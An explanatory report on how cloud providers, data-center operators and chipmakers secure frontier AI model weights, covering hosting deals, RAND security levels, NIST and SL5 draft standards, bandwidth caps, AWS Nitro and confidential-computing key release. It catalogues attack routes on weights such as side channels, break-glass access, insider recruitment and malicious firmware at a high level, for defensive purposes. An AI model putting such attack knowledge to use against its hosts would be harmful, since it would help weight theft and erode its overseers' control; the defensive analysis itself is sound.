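# Security work at cloud providers, data-center operators and chipmakers as protection for frontier AI

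## Who holds frontier models and who can reach them

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time. A few companies train them, including Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Training and running these models takes data centers full of specialized computers, and AI companies often rent both the buildings and the computers from cloud providers. The cloud providers may in turn lease the buildings from property firms and use chips designed by other companies.

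Security staff at cloud providers, data-center operators and chipmakers look after the locks, servers, networks and chip designs that frontier models depend on. Their work matters for AI safety because someone could steal or sabotage a model without going through the company that made it. Whether a career at one of these firms protects frontier AI as much as a security job at an AI company depends first on who holds the models and who can reach them.

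### Weights, checkpoints and clusters

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The policy research organization RAND (2024) singled out weights among an AI company's assets because all the spending on a model goes into producing them. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense, but still needs machines to run the copy and the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at the time below half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

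A thief who steals a model's weights also escapes the developer's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and they monitor customers and can cut them off. The monitoring happens on the developer's service, so it doesn't cover a copy running elsewhere. The trained refusals are part of the weights, so the copy keeps them, but Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security* that the thief can remove them. A stolen copy also can't be recalled. RAND knew of at least one leading model, arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly by 2024, and cited press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

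A model's weights are rarely stored in one place. Models train and run on *accelerators*, chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Each accelerator is packaged with very fast memory that holds part of the weights while the model runs. Fast links connect the accelerators in a rack, and other links connect the racks. The resulting *cluster*, with tens of thousands of chips or more, runs as one machine.

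Hardware in machines that large fails daily and sometimes hourly, and any one failure can halt a training run of several weeks, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* by Guo and Tomlinson (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Training software therefore saves *checkpoints*, copies of the partly trained weights from which the run can resume. A checkpoint from late in the run is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. After training, each group of machines that answers customers needs its own full copy of the weights. Thiergart said in 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' laptops, a practice she expected companies to reduce.

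RAND thought that a model's size helps the defender, since terabytes leaving a data center are easier to monitor than a page of design notes. Guo and Tomlinson are less optimistic, because data moves out of an AI data center fast and insiders can use that speed too.

### Who hosts whom

A *cloud provider* owns servers and rents access to them. The largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called *hyperscalers*. *Neoclouds* are newer companies that mainly rent out accelerators. The market research firm IDC (2026) gives CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius as examples.

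A *colocation operator* supplies the building, power, cooling and guards for computers that belong to someone else. In AI, the operator is often a data-center developer that builds a whole campus for one tenant, which changes the economics but not its staff's physical access to the computers. A *chipmaker* such as Nvidia or AMD designs the accelerators and supplies the low-level code that runs on them. A *host* is any outside firm whose servers or premises hold an AI company's weights.

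Anthropic has been fairly open about its hosts. In April, Anthropic (2026) called Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner. A month later, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* listed these arrangements:

- up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon
- 5 gigawatts from Google and the chip company Broadcom, starting in 2027
- $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud
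- a $50 billion program with the cloud firm Fluidstack, for which Anthropic (2025) had announced custom-built sites in Texas and New York
- all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs

ITPro's *Reports* adds a later $45 billion deal with Nscale, a London startup that split off from a bitcoin mining company in 2024. Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing in October. It includes SpaceX contracts worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The article also describes software that spreads Anthropic's work across four makes of chip at different providers. Anthropic built it to hold down costs and depend less on any one supplier. Presumably, several hosts therefore hold complete copies of the same model.

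OpenAI also rents. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* lists OpenAI as the user of a site under construction where Oracle owns the chips. Deutscher (2026) reported OpenAI's largest lease of the summer in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. In November, Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that the cloud firm TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD-based capacity under a six-year contract.

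Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX both develop AI and own data centers. All four also host Anthropic, a competitor. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said he was comfortable leasing out Colossus 1 because the company's AI arm had already moved its training to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. SpaceX still relies on Nvidia for its GPUs, while Google comes closer to controlling its models, data centers and chips because it designs its own TPUs.

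Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own computing needs first, or learn enough about its business to compete better. Partly for that reason, it has started a program called Anthropic Direct. Partners will find the land and power and continue to manage the sites, and Anthropic will pay them $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Forlini describes this as Anthropic essentially setting up its own data centers, but she also writes that it will lease the compute from the partners, so the machines too may belong to someone else.

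A related venture, Theseus Infrastructure, will develop and operate data centers and lease them to Anthropic. Its owners are Macquarie's funds and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves (Macquarie, 2026). The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* describes early talks on a similar direct lease of up to 1 gigawatt with a developer majority-owned by Apollo Global Management. If these plans work out, Anthropic will depend less on the hyperscalers and more on the companies that lease it data centers.

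### The layers beneath a model

Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data center into four zones. The *computing zone* contains the accelerators and the networks between them. The *data storage zone* holds the training data, the checkpoints and the finished weights. Users come in through the *access zone*, where a gateway checks who they are and routes their requests to the model. Administrators configure and monitor the other zones from the *management zone*.

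The zones lie side by side, but who can reach a model also depends on who controls each layer from the building up. The table below shows the usual division of control in a rented cluster. It includes the building, power and cooling, which Guo and Tomlinson leave out because NIST is handling them in a separate effort. Contracts vary, and an AI company that rents whole machines runs more of the middle layers itself.

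| Layer | Who usually controls it | Ways to copy a model | Ways to alter it | Ways to halt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Landlord or colocation operator | Carry off drives or servers | Tamper with hardware | Lock the tenant out |
| Power and cooling | Landlord, its equipment suppliers, the electric utility | No direct route | No direct route | Cut the power or let the hall overheat |
| Server and firmware | Cloud provider; hardware makers write the firmware | Run hidden code that reads memory | Replace the startup code | Switch the server off or break it |
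| Accelerator | Cloud provider owns it; chipmaker supplies firmware and drivers | Read weights out of its memory | Corrupt values in its memory | Ship a faulty update |
| Network | Cloud provider; between sites, the owner of the fiber | Intercept unprotected traffic | Change data on the way | Disconnect the machines |
| Management plane | Cloud provider's administrators | Give themselves access to storage or servers | Load different software | Restart, wipe or reassign machines |
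| Virtual machine | Cloud provider | Read a customer's memory from outside | Write to that memory | Pause or delete the machine |
| Model software | AI company | Export the weights | Retrain or swap the model | Withdraw it from service |

*Firmware* is the code built into hardware, which runs before and beneath the operating system. The *management plane* is the set of systems administrators use to configure, update and restart machines, and corresponds roughly to NIST's management zone. A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer, and several can share one real server. *Tenant isolation* is the set of barriers that keep each customer to its own share of the server. An intruder who takes over the access of anyone in the second column can reach everything that person can.

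Halting a model is the easiest of the three, because nearly everyone from the data center's landlord up can do it. Fortune (2026) quoted a post in which Musk wrote that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. The formal press release had no such clause, but the people who run Colossus 1 can physically turn it off either way.

Copying or altering a model takes deeper access, and the few people who can use the management plane have the most of it. Much of their power comes from the *baseboard management controller* (BMC), a small processor on each server that lets an administrator control the machine remotely. It has its own network connection and works independently of the operating system. According to Guo and Tomlinson, it can switch the server on and off, change its startup settings, and install new firmware. Malicious firmware can survive a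 fresh installation of the operating system and even a change of disks, so wiping a server between customers does not necessarily remove it.

When many parties share such machines, they face what Guo and Tomlinson describe as a three-way "Trust Dilemma". Users want their data to stay private, model owners need to protect their weights and algorithms, and operators must defend the data center against malicious code that a customer might bring in. These aims conflict in practice because an operator checking for malicious code would like to look inside the customer's workload, which the model's owner would like to prevent.

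Chipmakers offer a partial solution called *confidential computing*, which runs the workload inside a *trusted execution environment* (TEE). A TEE is a protected area of a processor meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading what runs there. Before sending anything in, an AI company can request *attestation*, a report signed by the hardware that identifies the device and the software it is running. The signature's reliability depends on the *root of trust*, the hardware component whose identity and startup checks underlie all later security checks. An AI company that relies on a TEE therefore has to trust the cloud provider's administrators less and the chipmaker more.

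How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. RAND's report sets out five *Security Levels*, each matched to a stronger class of opponent:

- **SL1:** amateurs
- **SL2:** professionals who go after easy targets as they find them
- **SL3:** criminal syndicates and insiders
- **SL4:** standard operations by the leading state cyber agencies
- **SL5:** top-priority operations by the most capable states

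Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that wants US AI companies to have the option of SL5. In May 2025 she informally estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with perhaps a few measures at SL4. RAND addressed its recommendations to the AI companies, but other firms control most of the items in the table, and Thiergart expects SL5 to require the hyperscalers and the government as well as the AI companies.

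### One model in a Texas hall

A site in Nueces County, Texas, shows how many firms can be involved in hosting a single model. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Reportedly Signs $35 Billion Lambda Cloud Deal* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic will rent about 350 megawatts there from the neocloud Lambda, and that Hut 8, a former cryptocurrency miner, is developing the project. The data center will contain Nvidia hardware. Nvidia will also hold the lease on the building, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude*, citing a Wall Street Journal report. Nvidia has invested in both Lambda and Anthropic.

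Suppose Anthropic serves Claude from this hall, Lambda runs the servers in the usual way, and Hut 8 still runs the building. Anthropic first sends an encrypted copy of the weights to Lambda's storage. As long as only Anthropic holds the key, neither a technician who steals a drive nor a Lambda administrator who copies the file can use the weights.

When the servers start up, firmware runs first, and Lambda's administrators can replace it through the BMCs. Nvidia wrote the accelerators' firmware, so a flaw in Nvidia's code or a stolen Nvidia signing key would be a risk in Texas and in every other data center with the same chips.

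Next, Claude's software decrypts the weights and spreads them over the memory of many GPUs. The weights are then exposed for as long as the model is in service, because the chips need the actual numbers and encryption on the disk no longer helps. Whoever controls the server running Claude can in principle read them, unless it uses a TEE, in which case that person first has to defeat Nvidia's design or the processor maker's.

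Customers' questions and the model's answers pass through a gateway. Someone who controls only the gateway can read or block conversations but can't reach the weights directly. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude through their own cloud storefronts. When a customer buys it that way, the gateway belongs to the cloud provider, which puts another company's staff between the customer and the model.

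Hut 8's staff don't need to touch any of this software, but they can stop the model by cutting the power, and they decide who has physical access to the racks. Under the reported terms, Anthropic's contract is with Lambda, and Nvidia holds the lease with Hut 8. Unless Anthropic negotiates with Hut 8 directly, its requirements for guards, locks and visitor logs have to reach Hut 8 through other companies' contracts.

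## What threat analyses and draft standards ask of infrastructure firms

Before an AI company can write requirements for guards and visitor logs into a contract, someone has to decide what level of security is sufficient. Four documents have attempted this since 2024: RAND's report, a think tank's gap analysis, a NIST draft and a draft standard for SL5. They are based on interviews, workshops and older standards, so they offer expert judgment rather than test results.

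### RAND's list of attacks

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The rest were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organizations, and two specialists in insider threats. RAND had no separate group for cloud providers, data-center operators or chipmakers, though it thanks Phil Venables, a former security chief of Google Cloud.

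RAND listed 38 *attack vectors*, ways of stealing a model's weights or getting closer to them. It included an attack if it found evidence that someone had carried it out, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that weren't public. The list covers only theft and leaves out altering or halting a model, although a host can do both.

The table below assigns each attack to the firm that controls the layer where it looks easiest to stop. RAND didn't consider which firm could stop each attack. Many attacks could go in two rows, and an AI company that rents whole machines becomes responsible for stopping many of those in the cloud provider's row.

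| Best placed to block it | Attacks on RAND's list |
|---|---|
| Data-center operator (5) | Walking in; leaving infected devices around; defeating electronic locks and cameras; armed break-in; wiretaps |
| Cloud provider (8) | Exploiting software flaws that have a fix, a partial fix or no fix; stockpiling unknown flaws; breaking encryption or login schemes; bugs in access-control software; neglected side entrances; crossing into isolated networks |
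| Chipmaker and other suppliers (7) | Side channels; breaking a chip's physical protections; flaws in AI drivers and libraries; sabotage of AI components; deliberate backdoors; stolen signing keys; compromised equipment |
| AI company (8) | Extracting weights through queries; training an imitation on the model's answers; prompts that trigger code; forgotten copies; misconfigured storage; laptops and phones elsewhere; tainted outside code; vendors with access to data |
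| Each firm, for its own people and accounts (9) | Phishing; password guessing; exposed credentials; using one account to reach another; bribery; extortion; planted job candidates; pressure on the organization; access the organization itself approved |
| Governments (1) | Military takeover |

By this count, outside firms are mainly responsible for defending against 20 of the 38 attacks, and the AI company for 8. The count indicates how broad the outside firms' share of the work is, but not how much of the risk they carry, because it gives phishing and a military takeover equal weight.

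Some attacks matter mostly because they enable others. A *side channel* is an unintended leak of information, such as through a chip's power use or radio emissions. Many people consider side channels too slow to leak a whole set of weights, but they can leak the key that decrypts the weights. Experts also warned RAND about "break glass" access, which lets a few people bypass several layers of encryption and permissions in an emergency or for legal reasons. A host that keeps such access for its own administrators gives intruders a way around defenses that the AI company paid for.

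RAND then asked the experts to rate how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each score is a rough estimate of the chance that one operation would get the attacker closer to the weights at an average tech company with only basic defenses. Eight of the attacks scored 1 for every class up to and including criminal syndicates and insiders, but higher for state agencies. A firm that worries only about criminals could therefore overlook these eight attacks.

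The scores are less certain than they look. Most experts commented on a minority of the attacks, and RAND used a "center of mass" of their views instead of calculating an average. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about physical access, wiretaps and side channels, supply chains, and the recruitment of insiders. Those categories cover every attack in the data-center operator's row.

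More interviews probably wouldn't settle this. Many of RAND's national security experts said that most of the top state operations they knew of had never become public, so nobody outside government can check the scores against a full record. The scores also describe an average tech company, not a hyperscaler. They don't measure how much harder an attack becomes when a hyperscaler hires ten more security engineers, which is what someone choosing a career would most want to know.

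### What each security level asks of a host

RAND used the scores to build a benchmark for each security level. It generally first requires a defense at the lowest level whose attackers can carry out the attack that the defense stops. At SL1 and SL2, hosts mostly need to provide what they already sell. For example, an AI company that stores its weights with a standard cloud provider already meets RAND's SL2 requirement for guarded data centers.

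SL3 asks more of the host:

- The weights sit on machines that no other organization shares, in a cloud network reserved for sensitive data, such as Amazon's government cloud.
- Every route from a public space to the machines passes at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints.
- Guards sweep the premises for intruders about every hour and for hidden devices about every month.
- The AI company or a high-end security firm handles physical security, rather than the owner of the building.
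- Any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material matches the AI company's own level of security.

A colocation operator that guards its own halls would not meet the fourth item, however good its guards were. RAND also rules out giving any third-party service access to the weights. Taken strictly, that excludes every host whose administrators could read the memory of a running server. Confidential computing is the obvious solution, but RAND doesn't call for it until SL4.

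At SL4, RAND suspected that standard cloud service would no longer be enough, though a "more boutique service" might be. The AI company's machines need at least their own room. Nobody may bring a phone or laptop near them, and neither one person nor two people together can get access to them without further approval. The company also has to audit the code in all its hardware, and RAND called GPUs and network cards a particularly large gap. SL5 adds a completely isolated network and requires hardware from the AI company itself or an extremely reliable supplier. RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024 and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

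The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about details at SL3. On the levels above SL3, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously slow a top-priority operation by a leading state. The experts almost unanimously supported confidential computing, which RAND in mid-2024 considered achievable soon but not yet ready for production.

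Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were moving toward SL3. This suggests that hosts' security staff could help soonest with the items on the SL3 list, though the estimate dates from 2025 and covers AI companies rather than their hosts.

### Standards that don't fit AI clusters

Hosts already follow security standards, and business customers often ask for audits against them. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, compares the most widely used standards with the way a frontier training cluster works. These include the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, the SOC 2 audit scheme, and SP 800-53, NIST's large catalog of security controls. The paper's main finding is that the standards were written without AI training in mind, though FAI still considers many of their controls essential.

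Ordinary security standards assume that important traffic crosses the edge of the data center, where a firewall can inspect it. But in a training cluster, huge volumes flow between accelerators over links with no inspection point. Monitoring tools that work in an office network may not keep up. Stopping the cluster to investigate an alarm also wastes expensive computing time, so the people on duty have a reason to hesitate.

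FAI found other gaps in the parts of a cluster that hosts and chipmakers control. Existing standards don't adequately cover who may read or change a checkpoint. An intruder in the management plane can spread from one machine to the whole cluster. The few companies that make AI hardware have little reason to accept a buyer's security terms. Outside classified settings, data-center standards rarely require enough protection against leaking radio signals.

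For now, FAI recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and writing an *overlay*, a document that adapts a general catalog of controls to one kind of system. It also recommends that operators treat the management plane as their most sensitive network, vet firmware suppliers, and protect checkpoint storage as strictly as their most privileged systems. Operators should also rehearse for incidents that ordinary response plans leave out, such as weight theft or a poisoned training run.

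FAI limited the analysis to training sites with one owner and one tenant. That scope fits Google training a model in its own building better than Anthropic using a hall that Hut 8 develops and Lambda runs. Dividing duties among a landlord, a cloud provider and an AI company is a separate problem that FAI leaves for later work.

NIST has started work on the kind of guidance FAI wants. Guo and Tomlinson built their July 2026 draft, SP 800-239, by comparing AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST had already published a threat analysis and an overlay. Comments closed on September 25. NIST intends the draft as groundwork for later guidelines, so it contains no security levels or numerical thresholds.

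Several threats in the draft are the cloud provider's responsibility. A customer might break out of a virtual machine and reach the server underneath, or find another customer's data in uncleared accelerator memory. A customer might also draw power or produce heat in ways meant to harm its neighbors. Even without an attacker, defective chips that pass factory testing can produce wrong results without any error message, a fault called *silent data corruption*, and spoil a training run. Operators can screen hardware and repeat calculations to catch such errors.

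Guo and Tomlinson's recommendations are broad. Operators should log queries and answers, check every user and device continuously instead of trusting whatever is inside the network, and require a person's approval for critical actions such as putting a new model into service. Operators should also use hardware roots of trust and confidential computing. A security engineer at a cloud provider would recognize nearly all of this. For now, the draft is probably most useful for giving AI companies and hosts a common vocabulary.

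The draft leaves out the building, power, cooling, site perimeter, supply chain and personnel. These exclusions cover almost everything a colocation operator's security staff do. They also include the remedies for some threats. Guo and Tomlinson call insiders a critical risk, for example, but the draft does not cover staff screening. RAND's SL3 benchmark, by contrast, covers even the air conditioners. RAND cites the theft of customer data from the retailer Target, in which the attackers broke into a heating and cooling contractor and used its access to Target's network.

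NIST is also preparing overlays of SP 800-53 for AI systems. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and was still collecting comments on an outline for one of the overlays in early 2026. FAI wants such overlays to cover the infrastructure too.

### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force has gone into more detail than NIST. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is an overlay of 43 controls on SP 800-53. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. The aim is to let AI companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The controls are meant for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

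The design has two layers. The outer layer is a network for training, research and internal use of models, with no connection to the internet. Inside it are *weight enclaves*, smaller isolated networks that hold the protected models and any system that needs direct access to their weights. Each enclave stays within one building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, so researchers can't log in and experiment freely there and instead work in the outer network, which has looser rules.

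Air gaps like this leak in practice. One expert told RAND that automated tests on classified networks found about 300 unintended contacts with the outside a year. That is one person's figure, but it helps explain why Thiergart and colleagues don't rely on the air gap alone.

**For the data-center operator**, the draft borrows from US government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken shell with radio shielding and, where safety codes allow, no windows. Every entrance must have a pair of interlocking doors. The draft bans wireless devices, so all equipment must use cables. The racks that process protected models need shielding that cuts radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times and escort everyone else, including vendors.

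The escort rule would be hard to follow in a working cluster, where hardware fails so often that technicians would be going in and out constantly. The operator would have to clear its repair staff to the highest tier or keep cleared escorts on every shift. Thiergart and colleagues propose rechecking people with that clearance every 13 months, but doubt that private vetting can catch a foreign state's agents without the government's help.

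The requirements call for **chipmakers** to change their accelerators. An accelerator should prevent its host server from reading its memory, even when an intruder has full control of that server. It should encrypt what it sends to other accelerators, resist physical tampering and run only signed code. It should also prevent *composition attacks*, in which someone arranges permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. Current accelerators don't offer all of these protections, according to Thiergart and colleagues.

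Engineers have to build such features in before *tapeout*, when the finished design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues therefore tell AI companies to approach chipmakers before a chip's architecture is fixed, to write the features into purchase contracts, and to test a sample of the chips on delivery. An AI company that buys its chips can ask for memory isolation, but only the chipmaker's engineers can build it in, which is the strongest argument in the four documents for security work at a chipmaker. A chip meant for use in 2028 is presumably well into design already.

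The main demand on the cloud provider is separation. Traffic between sites has to pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Suppliers have to put the same security terms into their subcontractors' contracts. In the Texas example, Anthropic's requirements would pass through Lambda and Nvidia to Hut 8.

The SL5 draft and RAND's report agree on many measures, including isolated storage, confidential computing and hardware limits on outgoing data. Their agreement is weaker evidence for these measures than agreement between independent documents would be, because the draft takes its definition of SL5 from RAND and both documents acknowledge help from Venables, Jason Clinton of Anthropic and Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind. All three are well placed to know what is practical.

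Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time, or whether any long-distance link can withstand attacks by a leading state. They also question the draft's rule that a company's security chief may certify the company's building.

### How far a bandwidth cap can help

RAND, NIST's draft and the SL5 standard all suggest limiting how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit at the boundary of each weight enclave, so that it holds even if an intruder controls every computer inside undetected. RAND mentions cables with limited bandwidth as one option.

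A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. Copying it out takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but about 93 days at 1 megabit per second, which gives defenders time to notice.

A thief may not need all 8 trillion bits. Models often work well when compressed to four bits per weight, which would halve the transfer time to 46 days, and even part of a model might be dangerous. RAND therefore advises setting limits as if the weights were a tenth of their real size or less. At a tenth of the size, stealing them under a cap of 1 megabit per second would take only nine days.

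Lowering the cap further would also leave less bandwidth for the model's answers, which use the same connection. Suppose each conversation produces 50 tokens per second. At RAND's ratio of four tokens to three words, a token is roughly 4.5 bytes of English text, so a conversation needs about 1,800 bits per second before compression. The table compares what different caps would allow.

| Outbound cap | Time to copy the whole model | Time to copy a tenth | Conversations it can carry |
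|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds | 5.6 million |
| 180 megabits per second | 12 hours | 74 minutes | 100,000 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days | about 550 |
| 12.7 kilobits per second | 20 years | 2 years | 7 |

The last row is RAND's example for SL4, which limits outgoing data to 5% of the weights' size per year. This would make theft over the network very slow, but would leave room for only seven conversations. Compressing the text would help somewhat, but images, video and activity logs would need much more room. A company that serves the public from one large cluster therefore can't set a cap low enough to protect the weights for long. It could set a smaller cap for each group of machines that holds a copy, but an intruder with access to many groups could take a different piece of the weights from each.

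RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about these caps. Some thought they were extremely useful and only slightly inconvenient, while others thought they would fail and also severely harm legitimate work. The experts may partly have had different uses in mind, since a limit that a few researchers could work within would shut down a public service. RAND's figures are also rough. Its SL5 benchmark lets 50 gigabytes a month leave an isolated network, with several people approving each transfer. For a one-terabyte model, that limit is looser than the one in the SL4 example. RAND says setting the thresholds properly needs more research.

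Thiergart and colleagues avoid the conflict by keeping public services off the SL5 network. They mainly have in mind a company whose models are more valuable for internal AI research than for serving customers. Such a company can keep systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave and remove the model's intermediate reasoning before sending results out. It can also have the protected model write only a plan, which weaker models outside then carry out. The standard gives no figure for the cap and assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Where they aren't, it calls for other protections.

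Training across several sites is harder to do under the SL5 draft's bandwidth cap. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links distant data centers with dedicated fiber so that they can train a model together almost in real time. The sites have to keep exchanging updates to the weights. With a trillion one-byte updates, a single exchange at 1 megabit per second would take the same 93 days as stealing the model. Under the draft, anything above the cap has to travel between enclaves on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make such training infeasible, and offer a daily delivery of disks as a speculative alternative, which a hyperscaler that has just paid for fiber is unlikely to welcome.

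A bandwidth cap doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive, and it barely slows the theft of something small, such as an encryption key or notes on how the company trains its models. It also depends on whoever maintains the hardware that enforces it. In a rented data hall, that would usually be the host's staff, who could replace a slow cable with a fast one.

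## What published designs and outside audits show about cloud and chip protections

The people who maintain a cluster can undo many of its protections, so cloud providers and chipmakers have tried to build machines whose data their own staff can't read. Most public information about these machines comes from the companies that sell them. Outsiders have examined a few of the designs, but either the seller paid for the review or the reviewers had incomplete documents.

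### How Amazon locks out its own staff

On an ordinary cloud server, a program called a *hypervisor* divides the hardware among several virtual machines. An administrator who can log in to the hypervisor can read every customer's memory. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, removed that login when it launched the Nitro System in 2017. All the modern servers it rents out now use Nitro.

*Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) describes the system's three parts. Circuit boards called Nitro Cards handle storage and networking, physically apart from the processor running the customer's code. A security chip acts as the root of trust and blocks unauthorized changes to the firmware. The third part is a small hypervisor with no remote login and no command line. AWS engineers maintain a server by sending it requests from a fixed list, and according to AWS, none of these requests gives even the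 most privileged employee access to customer data.

In late 2022 Amazon hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to check such claims. Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, describes the job as an architecture review of the Nitro design. Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, writes for Amazon and lists the seven claims that NCC Group affirmed:

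- Employees can't log in to a server.
- No administrative request can reach customer content on a server.
- Employees can't get at customer content on a server's own disks or on encrypted network drives.
- Employees can't get at encrypted data crossing the network.
- Every administrative request requires authentication and authorization.
- Every administrative request leaves a log entry.
- Servers run only tested and signed software, and employees can't install code on them directly.

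All the other claims depend on the last one, because anyone who could change Nitro's software could put the login back. Amazon's customers therefore rely on the people who write, test and sign that software. NCC Group's review did cover the development and administrative processes behind the requests.

NCC Group's review of Amazon's Nitro system found no gaps "as a matter of design". A design review can reveal a forgotten login, but it can't show that every server follows the design, and it doesn't involve trying to break into one. Amazon paid for the review, which is more than three years old and predates several Nitro features.

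Customers have few better ways to check these restrictions than the NCC review. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and a major Amazon customer, says outsiders may find it difficult to verify them, but accepts the review as third-party verification. Amazon also includes the restrictions in its service terms, so breaking them would breach a contract.

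Amazon's Nitro system does more to stop someone from copying data than from shutting down machines. NCC Group says Amazon chose a design in which a compromise by a malicious user has about the same impact as a small hardware failure. Presumably, such a user could shut down a few machines but couldn't read the data on them.

Amazon has since tried to prove part of the design mathematically. In June 2026 it launched the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small piece of the hypervisor that controls all access to virtual machines' memory. Amazon used *formal verification*, which proves that a property holds in every situation a program can encounter, given a mathematical model of the program, whereas ordinary testing covers only some of them. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, says the proofs establish that no one can read or change a virtual machine's private data without authorization. According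 to Wilson, the proofs run to 330,000 lines and have been checked by a computer.

The proofs cover the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. They assume that the hardware works correctly, so a flaw in the processor could still let an attacker through. They also assume that the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, is correct. Mulligan, Mure and colleagues, who worked on the verification, present it as an addition to testing and code review. At launch, Amazon planned to let third parties inspect the code and proofs but had not yet done so.

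The Isolation Engine runs on servers with Graviton5, Amazon's own general-purpose processor. Saidi doesn't mention AI accelerators. According to Wilson's slides, Nitro protects data on accelerators too, but none of the seven claims that NCC Group affirmed refers to them. An AI company that rents whole servers doesn't share them with other customers, so it gains more from Nitro's restrictions on Amazon staff than from the isolation between customers.

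### Protected virtual machines at Google and Microsoft

Google and Microsoft sell *confidential virtual machines*. The processor encrypts their memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so the hypervisor and anyone logged in to it see only encrypted data. Intel and AMD build this feature into their server processors as TDX and SEV-SNP, respectively. Earlier trusted execution environments (TEEs) had little memory and needed specially written software, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, while confidential virtual machines run ordinary programs.

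Pattern Labs and Anthropic group Google's and Microsoft's confidential virtual machines with Amazon's Nitro, but customers have to trust different companies. Amazon designed the Nitro hardware that is supposed to keep Amazon itself out. A confidential virtual machine at Google or Microsoft depends on a chip from Intel or AMD, which gives a customer who distrusts the cloud provider a second company to rely on. However, Google and Microsoft customers have to choose this type of machine, while Amazon says its restrictions apply to every modern server it rents out.

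Google also offers Confidential Space, which runs a customer's program inside a confidential virtual machine and attests to which program is running. In a related design from Google Cloud, a user's app checks the server's attestation before sending a question to an AI model, and encrypts the question so that only that server can read it. An AI company can use the same kind of check before it sends a server the key that decrypts its weights.

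### Releasing a model's key to a rented server

A large model runs mostly on the GPU, but software on the server's main processor controls the GPU, so both chips need protection. In a hypothetical example, Anthropic protects both on servers with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and AMD processors at Lambda's data center in Texas. Lambda is among the cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*.

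Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how the two chips start up. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how the key service then releases the key. Put together, the steps would run as follows:

1. Lambda turns on the GPU's confidential mode and restarts the GPU, which now runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The GPU also disables its debugging port and limits the server's BMC to basic health readings.
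2. The AMD processor starts a confidential virtual machine containing a *loader*, the program that will decrypt and run Claude.
3. Nvidia's driver in the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret key. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive the same key without sending it. From then on they encrypt the data that passes between the two chips.
4. The GPU signs a report on its identity and firmware, and the processor signs *measurements* of the virtual machine, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone changes the code. Nvidia runs an attestation service that compares both with known-good values.
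5. The loader sends the signed attestation to Anthropic's key service, along with a temporary public key that it has just created.
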